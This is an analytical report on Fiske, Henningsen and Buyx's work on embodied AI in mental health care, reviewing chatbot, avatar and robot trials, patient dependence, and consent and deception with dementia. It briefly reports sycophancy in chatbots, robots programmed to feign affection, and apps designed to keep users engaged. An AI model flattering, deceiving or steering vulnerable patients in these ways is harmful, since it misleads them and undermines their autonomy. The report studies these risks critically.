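# Amelia Fiske on embodied AI in mental health care and digital wellbeing

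## The 2020 chapter and the 2019 paper behind it

In mental health care, embodied artificial intelligence (AI) is software that responds to patients on its own and has a visible form, such as a chatbot's icon, an animated face or a robot. Developers have built such systems for people with depression, psychosis, dementia, autism and sexual disorders, partly in the hope of reaching people who have no therapist. Fiske, Henningsen and Buyx surveyed the field in a thirteen-page book chapter, *The Implications of Embodied Artificial Intelligence in Mental Healthcare for Digital Wellbeing* (2020). The chapter builds on their paper *Your Robot Therapist Will See You Now* (2019), published in the Journal of Medical Internet Research. This report's account of the chapter is based on its abstract and the book editors' introduction. Arguments known only from the 2019 paper are attributed to that paper.

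Amelia Fiske is a cultural anthropologist who did long fieldwork in Ecuador before moving into bioethics in 2017. She now works at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), as a senior researcher in its institute for medical history and ethics. Alena Buyx is a professor of medical ethics at the same university. Peter Henningsen, the clinician of the three, works in the department of psychosomatic medicine and psychotherapy at the university's hospital.

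### What the authors count as embodied AI

The 2019 paper's definition of embodied AI has two parts. The software must answer the patient without an expert guiding it, and it must have a presence the patient can interact with. A face icon on a screen is enough, so the software doesn't need a physical body.

Each part rules something out. The authors exclude software that analyzes brain scans or helps with a diagnosis, because it has no face and doesn't interact with the patient. They also exclude telemedicine, because the face the patient sees is a human therapist's, and online self-help courses, because the patient works through manuals and questionnaires alone.

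Five kinds of system remain:

- Chatbots. Woebot exchanges text messages with people who have depression or anxiety. It helps them recognise their emotions and habits of thought, and teaches ways to bring anxiety down.
- Avatars. The Avatar Project puts a computer-generated face on a screen for patients with psychosis who keep hearing voices.
- Companion robots. Paro, a furry robotic harp seal, keeps people with dementia company.
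- Robots for autistic children. Researchers are studying whether Kaspar can improve a child's social skills. The hope with robots of this kind is that a child who practises taking turns with a machine will later do it with other children.
- Sex robots. Roxxxy speaks, registers touch and learns a partner's preferences. The proposed medical uses run from erectile dysfunction to, far more contentiously, the treatment of paedophilia.

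The survey is slightly broader than the definition, because it includes training tools that don't treat patients. Medical students practise interviewing on "virtual patients", and Kognito, a program with an avatar, trains college students and staff to notice when someone is at risk of suicide.

Fiske and colleagues put a toy seal and a sex robot in one analysis because earlier studies had mostly looked at a single application and had rarely asked what happens when AI enters mental health care as a whole. That seems fair, but an analysis of the whole field can cover the differences between applications only in general terms. Consent, for example, is a much greater concern when staff hand Paro to someone with advanced dementia than when a healthy adult downloads an app.

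The definition is also dated. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and many people now take problems to general-purpose chatbots that they might once have taken to a counsellor. The authors exclude software that is not intended to interact with patients. Read strictly, this would exclude these chatbots, although they raise most of the same issues.

### The method and the seven recommendations

The methods section of the 2019 paper is two sentences long. The authors searched the literature by theme and examined what they found in light of the four established principles of medical ethics: beneficence (do the patient good), nonmaleficence (do no harm), respect for autonomy (let patients decide for themselves) and justice (share care and its burdens fairly). They name no databases, search terms or rules for choosing studies. The paper is therefore a survey by people who know the area, and when they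 call the evidence promising or thin, they are giving their judgement rather than the result of a systematic count.

The analysis has three steps. The first covers benefits and draws on the principle of beneficence. A virtual therapist is always available and does not lose patience or judge. Some patients would rather admit to a machine that they have not followed their treatment plan. The authors think the largest benefit is that a chatbot can reach people in remote places, people without insurance, and people who would never walk into a clinic.

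The second step covers problems common to all the applications. The authors discuss malfunction and data security under nonmaleficence. They cite two cases from an interview study of robots in health care, in which one woman got stuck in a lift with a robot and a robot ran over another woman. They add that no guidance yet existed on AI specific to mental health services, nor any recommendations on how to prepare young doctors for patients who use these tools.

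Justice also matters here, because whether a therapy chatbot is acceptable depends on what else is available. A chatbot is better than nothing where there are no services, but it is no substitute for trained staff where a health system already offers several levels of care. The danger is that an administrator might use the first case to justify replacing existing care, or that people in a poor region might get chatbots instead of the clinicians they were still hoping for. Because the same product can be a gain in one district and a loss in another, a trial of the product alone could not settle whether a health service should adopt it.

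In the third step, Fiske and her co-authors discuss problems that arise in use: how software should handle a patient at risk, what patients understand and consent to, whether therapy works without a human therapist, bias in algorithms, and long-term effects on how people treat each other and think about illness. Among the long-term effects, they worry about reductionism, because a sex robot, for example, may help with one symptom without changing the relationships and circumstances in which the problem arose.

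They end with seven recommendations, here in brief:

1. Decide which applications need regulatory approval and health technology assessment (the formal review that medical products go through), and make provision for those that people use without a professional.
2. Have the professional associations write guidelines on good use and on the training of young doctors, including for blended care, which combines sessions with a clinician and digital tools.
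3. Treat AI as an addition to existing services, never as an excuse for cutting them, and measure its effect on them.
4. Ideally, keep embodied AI under the supervision of trained professionals. Require apps outside the health system to show that they can assess risk and refer people to help.
5. Use the systems transparently, and work out guidance on consent, vulnerability, manipulation, coercion and privacy.
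6. Check the algorithms for bias, open them to public debate, and train clinicians to explain them to patients.
7. Study the effects on the therapeutic relationship (the working bond between patient and therapist), on other relationships and on the patient's sense of self, and keep watching over the long term.

Only the second recommendation specifies who should carry it out. The others leave open who should do the work or pay for it, which is common in papers of this kind and makes it hard to tell later whether anyone followed the advice.

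The authors' descriptions of the evidence are also in tension. In their conclusion they write of "demonstrated benefits", but earlier in the paper they concede that for most applications large, rigorous studies either did not exist or were still at the pilot stage. The earlier description more accurately reflects the evidence available in 2019.

### From principles to the people affected

Fiske and colleagues complained in 2019 that developers often design these systems without explicitly considering ethics. None of the seven recommendations fully addresses this, since they concern approval, training, use and research rather than how the design team works. Fiske, Buyx and other co-authors took up the problem in a proposal for "embedded ethics", which Nature Machine Intelligence published on 31 July 2020, three weeks before the book containing the chapter came out.

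The idea is that an ethicist joins an AI project on its first day, goes to team meetings and raises problems while the engineers can still change something. In the TUM interview *Ethics must be part of the development process*, Buyx described an example from a research centre in Garmisch-Partenkirchen that develops robot assistants for old people. The plan was to build model apartments with few doors or separate rooms, because robots move more easily in open space. At a joint meeting it came up that elderly residents used to private rooms might find this upsetting, which the engineers had not explicitly considered. Buyx could not rule out that companies would use an embedded ethicist as cover, and she thought that ethical AI would in the end require laws, codes of conduct and perhaps state incentives.

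Fiske returned to AI in psychotherapy several times. Her TUM profile page, *Dr. Amelia Fiske*, lists a 2021 German paper with Eva Kuhn, Henningsen and Buyx on therapy with an autonomous AI, and two papers with Michael Holohan. One of the papers with Holohan is on transference, in which a patient redirects feelings from other relationships onto the therapist.

Her main project is now PARTIALJUSTICE, short for "participatory algorithmic justice", which studies people whom AI has harmed or may harm. TUM's *Dr. Amelia Fiske earns ERC grant funding for research project* (2024) announced that the European Research Council had awarded it a Starting Grant, a type of award worth up to 1.5 million euros. The project runs from September 2025 to August 2030, according to its TUM page, *PARTIALJUSTICE*.

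In *Giving a voice to those affected by AI*, a project summary on the European Union's research portal, CORDIS, Fiske argues that ethicists and social scientists have mostly answered the harms of AI with principles, and developers with technical fixes. She wants the affected communities to identify the harms and design the remedies. Her team does ethnographic fieldwork first, then holds design workshops with the same people. By that description, the 2019 paper belongs to the approach she now finds insufficient, since she and her co-authors applied principles to a body of literature and interviewed no patients.

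The field sites have changed since the award. The 2024 plan was to study European border controls, African public health and the preparation of training data in Latin America. When Fiske won a Women's Impact Award in 2026, she listed different sites in the Falling Walls interview *Breaking the Wall of Algorithmic Injustice*: environmental effects of AI in Germany and the UK, global health in Zimbabwe, the courts in Colombia and digital labour in India. She also described a story she is turning into a comic with a graphic artist. It comes from a woman who has led work on algorithmic accountability standards in Latin America, and who found that an AI programme meant to bring services to marginalised women had wasted public money and failed them. None of the sites involves therapy, so the project may improve the method without adding evidence on mental health.

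### The chapter and its volume

The chapter is the tenth of thirteen in *Ethics of Digital Well-Being*, edited by Christopher Burr and Luciano Floridi. The publisher's page dates the book to August 2020 and places it in Springer's Philosophical Studies Series. The British Library's record has a table of contents that does not match the printed book, perhaps from an earlier plan, and Fiske's own profile page lists the wrong publisher and a slightly different title. The editors' introduction, *The Ethics of Digital Well-Being* (Burr and Floridi, 2020), is a safer guide. According to it, the other chapters cover topics such as online manipulation, self-care apps, social media and the economics of wellbeing. The chapter belongs to the last group, on health, along with one by Nick Byrd on depression and one by Michael Thornton on the concept of disease. The editors use all three to ask when an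 automated decision gives anyone a right to intervene.

Each of the seven sentences in the chapter's abstract closely matches one in the abstract that Fiske and colleagues submitted to the journal in December 2018. The published paper has a different abstract, set out under headings, and the same sentences appear mostly in its introduction and conclusion. The changes in wording are small, such as "exclusively" becoming "solely".

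Two points stand out in the 2020 abstract. One is a "persistent gap" between the quick development of these tools and their adoption by clinicians and patients. The other is a call for better studies, including randomised controlled trials, which assign people by chance to a treatment or a comparison group. Both points were already in the 2018 draft. They are somewhat in tension, because slow adoption is a problem only for tools that work, and if nobody has yet run the trials, it looks like ordinary caution.

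In the draft, the authors also announced an ethical analysis, "in light of the demonstrated potential", and a set of recommendations. The 2020 abstract omits both announcements, including the word "demonstrated". The authors may have just been shortening the text. An abstract is weak evidence of what thirteen pages contain, so it would be rash to conclude that they had dropped their recommendations or become less enthusiastic about the technology.

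The most obvious addition in the chapter is the word "wellbeing", which is in the title but not in the abstract or the five keywords. The move from a medical journal to a philosophy series ought to matter here, because clinicians will ask whether a chatbot is safe and reduces symptoms, while philosophers will ask whether it makes the patient's life go better.

Burr and Floridi decline to define digital wellbeing precisely, because each chapter stresses a different side of it and because they doubt that it differs in any meaningful way from wellbeing as such. They use the term "loosely" for the study of what digital technologies have done to our wellbeing and to our idea of a good life, which describes a field of research more than a condition a person could be in. In a separate literature review, Burr, Taddeo and Floridi (2020) use it for the influence of digital technologies on what counts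 as a good life for a human being. For patients, the practical sense is the effect of a technology on how well their lives go for them.

The editors' primer on theories of wellbeing shows where people could still disagree. A woman with dementia might grow calm and cheerful with Paro on her lap, believing that the seal is alive. Hedonists, who think only pleasure and pain matter, will say that she is better off. Those who think wellbeing lies in getting what one wants will ask whether she would still want the seal if she understood what it was. On an objective list theory, some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whatever they feel about them, so her contentment may come with a loss that no mood scale would detect.

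Psychologists have a related dispute. Burr and Floridi recall that the older view treated wellbeing as what remains once a disorder such as depression has gone. Positive psychology, a movement that began around 2000, rejected this and set out to measure happiness and satisfaction in their own right. On the newer view, a trial that measured only symptoms does not by itself show whether wellbeing improved. The editors also describe self-determination theory, which holds that people need competence, autonomy and close ties to others to do well. If that is right, a patient's consent and bond with a therapist are themselves part of wellbeing, and a chatbot that improved someone's mood while weakening either could still leave that person worse off.

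## Effects on patients' wellbeing

Fiske and colleagues most wanted chatbots and avatars to reach remote and uninsured patients, but they also hoped these tools would catch problems early and help high-risk groups such as veterans. Someone with a mild complaint could start using one at once, without slow screening and admission, and might move on to ordinary treatment later.

To support the idea that some patients feel less shame in front of a machine, Fiske and her coauthors cite a study in which patients leaving hospital overwhelmingly preferred having a virtual agent rather than a human handle their discharge. But the patients preferred it because they could set the pace of the information, so the study is better evidence that staff rush patients than that patients feel less shame with a machine.

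Software that is always available and stores everything a patient tells it could also provide care for people with mild depression, leaving clinicians more time for severe cases. Clinicians would gain time only if they spent less of it on the software than they would have spent on those patients. Wider access to care would also be worth little unless the people who gained it got better.

### The trials behind the 2019 paper

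Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017), in *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression*, tested the chatbot Woebot in a trial of 70 students who described themselves as depressed or anxious. They randomly assigned 34 students to use Woebot for two weeks and 36 to receive a link to an e-book on depression in college students. Woebot asked about the student's mood and then taught some cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which trains people to notice and correct distorted thinking. Its replies came mostly from a decision tree, and students learned on the first day that it was closer to a self-help book than to a person.

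Afterwards the Woebot group averaged 11.1 on a 27-point depression questionnaire and the e-book group 13.7. The difference was 0.44 standard deviations, just under the 0.5 conventionally called medium, and both averages are still in the range for moderate depression. The groups did not differ on anxiety, or on positive feelings such as interest and excitement. The students knew which group they were in, and 31% of the e-book readers dropped out against 9% of the Woebot users. Some of the trial's authors worked for the company behind Woebot. Fiske and colleagues mention the fall in depression but not the result for anxiety.

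The trial also gives little support to the argument that AI would widen access to care. Fitzpatrick and colleagues point out that free or cheap counselling is widely available on American campuses, and that students stay away mainly because of stigma. If the result supports any of the expected benefits, it is the reduction in shame, which the trial did not measure.

For *AVATAR therapy for auditory verbal hallucinations in people with psychosis*, Craig, Rus-Calafell and colleagues (2018) recruited 150 patients in south London who had heard distressing voices for at least a year despite treatment. Half of them built a computer-generated face for the voice they most wanted to change. In each of six weekly sessions, they spent 10 to 15 minutes standing up to this avatar, which gradually became less hostile. The other half had supportive counselling of the same length. At 12 weeks, the avatar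 group's score for the severity of the voices was 3.8 points lower than the counselling group's on a 44-point scale, an effect size of 0.8. By 24 weeks, the counselling group had improved as well, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

In the 2018 AVATAR trial, a therapist voiced the avatar from a second room, watching the patient over a video link and using a control panel to speak either as themselves or as the avatar. Fiske and colleagues describe avatars of this kind as interacting with patients through "intelligent algorithms", which is wrong for this trial. Because a therapist spoke for the avatar, the system falls outside their own definition and is closer to the telemedicine they excluded. A therapist still supports the conversation in the newer, multi-centre trial that Craig describes in *AVATAR therapy* (2025). The 2018 result is good evidence that a skilled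 clinician can use an animated face to help patients, but it provides no evidence about AI.

### The trials they called for

Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College published the first randomised trial of a therapy chatbot that generates its own replies, Therabot, in NEJM AI in March 2025. They enrolled 210 people with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and gave 106 of them Therabot for four weeks. According to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026), users' depressive symptoms fell by 51% on average, their anxiety by 31% and their concerns about eating by 19%.

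Those percentages describe change among the users, and people who join a trial at a bad time often improve somewhat anyway, so the comparison with the other 104 participants matters more. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* reports that the users improved more than the comparison group at both four and eight weeks. But the comparison group was on a waiting list, while the users spent about six hours with Therabot on average, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit six hours of some other friendly attention would have produced. Jacobson and Heinz have also founded a company to bring Therabot to market.

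Few studies have compared chatbots with a stronger alternative than a waiting list, and their results conflict. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a review of trials in university students, reports a benefit of about 0.4 standard deviations for both depression and anxiety compared with little or no intervention. In two comparisons with another conversational program, the chatbot had no reliable advantage, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule one out.

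Woebot did better in a later trial. *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* reports that after four weeks it was no worse than a clinician-led CBT group at reducing depression, and that the trial's report gave no effect size. *App-based conversational agents for tinnitus distress and mental health* notes that the app has since been withdrawn.

In a trial published in JAMA Network Open in April 2026, Anat Schoshani and colleagues assigned distressed university students to 12 weeks with a conversational AI, to face-to-face group therapy or to a waiting list. The students with the AI ended up less anxious than those in group therapy, according to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026). The result favours the technology, but the trial did not compare it with individual therapy. The investigators thought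 AI best suited to "an adjunct or early intervention tool", as quoted in Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI may help reduce anxiety in young adults*.

There is less evidence that access alone helps. Yesil (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* that new and expectant mothers given access to a generative chatbot had no fewer symptoms of anxiety or depression over a year, which is far longer than most of these trials last.

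The broadest evidence on generative chatbots comes from a November 2026 meta-analysis. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the analysis, which appeared in the same journal as the 2019 paper. Across 20 randomised trials, the chatbots reduced depression by 0.21 standard deviations, but a stricter statistical method could not exclude an effect of zero. The reduction in anxiety was not statistically significant. The reviewers rated 14 of the trials at high risk of bias and only two at low risk, and few trials followed people beyond three months.

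Dropout is one reason for the poor ratings. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, an earlier meta-analysis, reports two trials in which dropout rates differed between the groups by 24% and 34%. If the people a chatbot doesn't help drop out, the results from those who stay will make it look effective.

Chatbots built on CBT do somewhat better on depression than on anxiety. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* reports an effect size of 0.40 for depression across ten studies and practically no effect on anxiety across eight. The 2017 Woebot trial showed the same pattern. These chatbots probably relieve depression a little for some weeks, but hardly anyone has checked whether the relief lasts. Their effect on anxiety is doubtful.

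### Malfunction, dependence and withdrawal

The malfunctions Fiske and colleagues had in mind were robots that injure people and chatbots that stop working. A generative chatbot can also do harm while working normally. During the Therabot trial, staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies such as medical advice. The trial's good results were therefore achieved with a supervised chatbot, and the time staff spent supervising it has to be subtracted from the time it was supposed to save.

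No one knows how often such harms happen in ordinary use. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a review in npj Digital Medicine that drew on 119 papers to catalogue 22 types of mental health harm from chatbots. The reviewers conceded that it was still unclear how often problems such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) occur and how they affect users.

Of the possible long-term harms, Fiske and colleagues worried most directly about attachment. A patient might become dependent on a robot that relieves loneliness, and might spend less time with other people as a result of spending more with artificial company. This is plausible partly because the robot is always available, which Fiske and colleagues list as a benefit. Their evidence was slight, consisting of an interview study and observations of how people treat AIBO, a robot dog.

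Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI have since run a much larger test, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral chatbot voice or an expressive one, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the study, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels.

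However, the time participants spent chatting was not randomly assigned, and a person having a lonely month may turn to the chatbot more. Participants used it for only about five minutes a day on average, the associations were small, and there was no group without a chatbot. Loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly on average over the four weeks, but the authors concede that a holiday or the season could explain both changes.

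For the same amount of use, people randomly assigned to talk about personal matters were slightly lonelier than those assigned to open-ended conversations, but less dependent on the chatbot. Among heavy users, impersonal conversation was associated with more dependence. This counts against the idea that people become dependent on chatbots because they confide in them. But the participants were ordinary adults, most of whom had never used a companion chatbot, and patients in distress may react differently.

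*Living with AI Companions* (2026) covers a longer period and people who had chosen this kind of company. It followed users of Character.AI, a service for conversations with artificial characters, for about a year. Sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing through less contact with other people, the route Fiske and colleagues described. Only 439 of the 1,182 original participants answered the second survey, and the researchers' statistical correction cannot fully make up for the missing answers. The researchers also did not assign companions at random, so participants' friendships may have faded before they turned to chatbots. About a quarter of those who answered the second survey had given up chatbots, which suggests that many such attachments end on their own.

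### Learning from robots

In the Technical University of Munich's *Robot therapists need rules* (2019), a press release about the paper, Buyx raised the concern that autistic children might learn to interact better with robots but not with people.

The studies in the 2019 paper can't settle this. The paper cites a review in which autistic people performed better with robots than with human therapists, behaved socially towards the robots and spoke more spontaneously during the sessions. All of this occurred while the robot was present. If Buyx were right, one would also expect people to do better with a robot than with a person. The paper's reference for a randomised trial of Kaspar is a plan for a feasibility study and has no results.

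The evidence available when the paper was written doesn't settle whether children use the skills they learn from a robot when they are with people. A child who takes turns well with the robot Kaspar may not do so with other children in the playground. A proper test would have a robot and a human teach the same skill to different children, then observe each child some weeks later with an unfamiliar person and no robot in the room.

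Fiske and colleagues raise the same problem of transfer for sex robots, where the stakes are higher. Some researchers have asked whether such robots could reduce sexual assault or help treat paedophilia. Critics reply that childlike models, or robots programmed to resist advances, could encourage men to see women and children as objects and make such crimes more common. Neither side had evidence from trials, which will be hard to run because the outcome that matters is a crime against someone else. Measures of the patient's wellbeing would miss most of this harm, since it would fall on other people.

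Patients may not want robots. In 2023, Nagel, Hollmann and colleagues asked 205 German-speaking adults whether various tools would be useful in psychotherapy (*Attitudes toward artificial intelligence and its application in psychotherapy*, 2026). On a scale where 3 is neutral and 5 is full agreement, apps scored 3.3, chatbots 2.7 and robots 2.3. Opinions of chatbots may well have changed since then. The question about robots specified human facial features, so the low score may not apply to a furry robotic seal. Most respondents had never been in therapy, although those who had were no more or less favourable to using AI in therapy.

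### Why symptom scores do not settle wellbeing

Most of the trials use symptoms as their main outcomes, so they share the reductionism that Fiske and colleagues feared. A man whose depression has a lot to do with debt and living alone might score better after a month of exercises on distorted thinking, even though neither circumstance has changed.

Burr and Floridi explain that psychologists' best-known measure of subjective wellbeing combines frequent positive feelings, infrequent negative feelings and satisfaction with life. Depression questionnaires mostly capture the negative feelings, and researchers who have looked at the other components have found little effect. Woebot made no difference to positive feelings in a 2017 study. In the meta-analysis of 20 trials that Yesil summarises, negative feelings eased moderately, but positive feelings did not significantly improve. Craig and colleagues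 found no significant difference in quality of life, even at 12 weeks, when the voices heard by the avatar group had eased most. *A Hybrid AI-Assisted Framework for Anxiety Support* cites a review of 35 studies in which conversational agents reduced depression and distress but had no significant effect on overall psychological wellbeing.

A result that isn't significant doesn't prove that there is no effect, and wellbeing may simply change more slowly than symptoms.

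Companion robots are the hardest case to judge because they offer only comfort. The 2019 paper calls their results promising, but cites only a newspaper article and a 2012 review for this. More recently, *Examining the Potential of Social Robots to Increase Adherence in Internet-based CBT* reported that people stuck with an online course better and were more satisfied when a social robot accompanied it. Their loneliness and depression scores did not improve, perhaps because they were fairly well to begin with and had only three sessions.

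Suppose a depressed widower who rarely leaves his flat gets a companion robot. He knows it is a robot, unlike the woman with dementia who takes Paro for a living seal. He talks to it every evening and feels calmer, but after some months he has stopped ringing his sister. The three theories of wellbeing in Burr and Floridi's introduction can be applied to his case, although Fiske and colleagues do not argue this way.

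A hedonist counts the patient's calm evenings in full, even though a machine produces them. Losing touch with his sister matters only if it affects how he feels, now or later. If the robot breaks down in three years and he has nobody left to ring, his wellbeing over his whole life may be lower than it would have been without the robot. Judging the robot's effect on hedonist grounds therefore requires a long follow-up, which most of the trials lack.

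On a desire theory, whether the robot has made him better off depends on what he wanted. It has if he wanted less silent evenings, but not if he wanted someone to care how his day went, because nobody does, however well the robot imitates caring. Many desire theorists count only informed desires, and would ask whether he would have accepted the robot if he had known that the calls to his sister would stop.

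An objective list usually includes both pleasure and friendship, so the robot gives him more pleasure while he loses some friendship. That loss counts even if he doesn't mind it. The robot couldn't easily count as a friend either. Fiske and colleagues observe that relationships with intelligent devices are neither mutual nor symmetric, and most accounts of friendship require at least mutuality.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether the robot replaces his calls to his sister. If he had nobody to ring before the robot arrived, it displaces no one, and all three theories can count the calmer evenings as a gain, unless he wanted a person's company. Researchers testing companion robots could therefore learn a good deal by recording how often patients see or telephone other people, both before the robot arrives and a year afterwards.

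## Patients' autonomy: consent, deception and influence

The 2019 paper's discussion of autonomy mainly concerns the many intended users who, unlike the widower with the companion robot, cannot understand what the system is or send it back. It starts from the requirement that patients understand an application well enough not to mistake it for a person. Fiske and colleagues give the example of a patient who assumes that a doctor is writing the chatbot's messages or reading hers. She might mention a plan to harm herself and wait for a call from a doctor who has not seen her message.

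In a hospital, staff can explain a treatment and check that the patient has understood it before she consents. Nobody does this for someone who downloads an app, or whose family puts a robot in the living room. Children, people with dementia or intellectual disabilities, and people in an acute phase of schizophrenia may be unable to consent. Fiske and her co-authors leave open how software could tell whether a patient has understood, and what should happen if she hasn't.

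They also write, citing a review of research on robots, that people comply more readily with a robot's request than with a person's. This could help a patient make a difficult change, but the novelty of the device might also sway her, and a lonely patient has nobody to discuss the robot's suggestions with. They conclude that the line between helping and manipulating is often unclear. The requirement of honesty is hard to dispute, but later experiments support only part of the empirical claim about compliance.

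Some patients want a machine because no other person is present. The hospital discharge study was weak evidence about shame, but it better supports an argument about autonomy. Patients who set the pace can stop and go back, which Fiske and colleagues think is especially important for people who read poorly. Someone who can ask a machine the same question five times may end up better informed than someone who nods at a busy doctor. Keeping such patients away from chatbots for their own protection would also override their choice.

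Honesty matters more when patients prefer to confide in a chatbot. A man who tells a chatbot he has stopped taking his tablets, because he is ashamed to tell his doctor, is relying on no person reading what he writes. If his clinic reads the transcripts without telling him, it misleads him as badly as if it had let him think the chatbot was a doctor.

### A monitoring robot and a woman with dementia

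Suppose an 82-year-old woman with moderate dementia lives alone. Her son wants to install a robot that chats with her, reminds her to take her tablets, films the rooms, and alerts him if she falls or goes out at night.

To consent, she would have to understand that the thing in the hall is a machine, that it is filming, and who can see the film. She would also have to understand what might follow, for instance that footage of a few bad nights could persuade her son to look for a care home. She would probably care most about that risk, but the manufacturer's leaflet is unlikely to include it.

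Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, her capacity to consent is judged separately for each decision. She has capacity if she can understand, retain and weigh the relevant information and communicate a choice. Retaining the information only briefly doesn't rule out capacity. She may therefore be able to agree to the tablet reminders but not to the cameras.

If she can't decide about the cameras, being her son doesn't give him formal authority to decide for her. He needs a lasting power of attorney that she granted while she still could, or a court must appoint him as her deputy. Anyone who decides for her must act in her best interests and consider her past and present wishes. If she keeps throwing a towel over the camera, she is objecting, whatever her son has signed. He has his own interest in the decision, since he would sleep better with the robot there.

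Neither the mother nor her son can consent on behalf of a neighbour whom the camera films. Fiske and colleagues expected video to need its own privacy protections partly because it captures people other than the patient, and they also worried about hacking and unauthorised monitoring. Burr, Taddeo and Floridi note in their literature review that people's expectations of privacy are often highest at home. They describe a simpler device that only controls access to rooms, which its designers intended to balance safety and autonomy. Similarly, a sensor on the front door could alert the son when his mother goes out at three in the morning, without filming her in her nightdress.

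It is harder to say when the robot deceives her. Fiske and colleagues mention that some studies distinguish "suspension of disbelief" from deception, and say the distinction needs more investigation in practice. One workable test is what she would say if someone asked her what the robot is. If she wishes it good night but tells her teasing son that she knows it's a machine, she is playing, much as people do with dolls. She is not playing if she thinks a nurse is watching her through it.

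Whether anyone has deceived her then depends on where the belief came from. A son who tells her that the robot is the nurse is lying. A manufacturer that programs the robot to say it missed her is encouraging the mistake. If she came to the belief on her own, nobody has deceived her yet, but the people around her have to decide whether to correct her.

A woman with dementia may know what the robot is in the morning but not in the evening, and correcting her every night could upset her for no gain. Leaving a comforting mistake alone is easier to defend than using it. If she takes her tablets because she thinks the robot is a nurse telling her to, her family is using a false belief to steer her, even though the tablets are good for her.

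### When software decides to intervene

The robot also makes decisions. When it classifies a walk at night as wandering and alerts the son, it starts an intervention in her life. This raises the editors' question of when an automated decision gives anyone a right to intervene. Burr and Floridi count classification itself as a decision, even in systems that only advise a human.

Their argument starts with treatment in the clinic, which professional and patient normally choose together because health involves values as well as facts. The professional weighs the risk, and the patient's informed consent then makes it permissible to do something that might otherwise wrong her. Consent can do this partly because the professional is accountable to a formal health system and partly because the two have communicated successfully. In mental health care, the professional often has to keep explaining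 the treatment throughout its course.

Outside the clinic, these supports are largely missing. Burr and Floridi give the examples of school administrators who use predictive analytics and social media data to find vulnerable pupils, and financial firms that use AI to spot customers whose mental health may lead to money trouble. Neither group has a clinician's duties or talks with the person concerned as a clinician would. The editors add that even within health care it is unclear how automated decisions fit into shared decision-making, so there is no settled clinical model to copy. They see no reason in principle why schools or courts couldn't develop suitable safeguards, but expect each setting to need its own.

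The point about explanation seems stronger than the one about accountability. A customer who ticks a box has had no conversation, whereas banks and schools answer to regulators, though rarely for how an alert affects someone's state of mind. In *Reimagining Digital Well-Being in an Age of Digital Twins*, Burr (2024) recalled that the theme had long worried him because he values informed, autonomous decisions. He called it a political matter when a few influential people choose to move agency into machines.

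The literature review discusses software that looks for suicidal posts on social media. Writing about suicidal thoughts can be therapeutic, and an algorithm may not be able to tell such a post from a sign of danger. A clinician who acts on a false alarm could intrude on someone who was coping.

Errors may also affect some patients more than others. Fiske and colleagues warn that algorithms can carry racist or sexist bias, and that a device's competing goals can produce bias too. For example, a company may want patients to keep using an app that is supposed to help them need it less.

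Fiske and her co-authors recommend that clinicians explain algorithms to patients, which was easier to do in 2019. A clinician could then show a patient the branches of Woebot's decision tree, but a generative model has nothing comparable. The son and his mother probably need a more practical explanation anyway, of what sets off an alert, who receives it, and how often the robot is wrong about people like her.

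### Do people comply more readily with machines?

Later research gives a more mixed picture of compliance than the 2019 paper. In an experiment described in *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025), people doing a tedious computer task protested significantly more to a robot than to a human experimenter. *A Matter of Height* (2025) reports that people comply more with a robot that acts as a peer than with one that acts as a supervisor, which is a reason to doubt that patients will defer to a robot therapist's authority.

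The concern about vulnerable people has better support. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) cites a study in which children went along with a group of robots while adults tended to resist. In *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* (2025), people followed a robot's suggestions about allocating resources in 22 of 36 attempts. The experiment was too small to show which features of the robot mattered, but all participants thought it would have been more persuasive if it had known more about them.

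In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested this on a much larger scale, with a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Most participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. The researchers randomly varied the model's safety instructions, how actionable its advice was, and whether it had the participant's personal details. A control group talked to the model about hobbies.

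Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter reported following the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Access to personal details raised the share who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, and the other two variations made no reliable difference. People were about as likely to follow high-stakes advice as low-stakes advice. Even among those who rated their problem as very severe, 62% followed the advice.

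Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal matter felt slightly worse than the hobby group, but by the follow-up there was no difference. People who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies.

No human gave advice in the trial, so it does not show that people comply more with a machine than with a person. It relied on participants' own reports of what they had done, and the high figure for hobbies suggests that much of the advice was easy to follow or that people wanted to please the researchers. The participants were not a clinical sample. A filter removed potentially harmful replies, which made up 0.09% of the model's messages, and much of the advice participants followed may have been sensible.

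Luettgau and colleagues told participants clearly that the advice came from a language model and that they should treat it with caution, and three quarters followed it anyway. That warning may be the most important detail for the 2019 argument, because disclosure prevents one kind of deception but does little to reduce influence.

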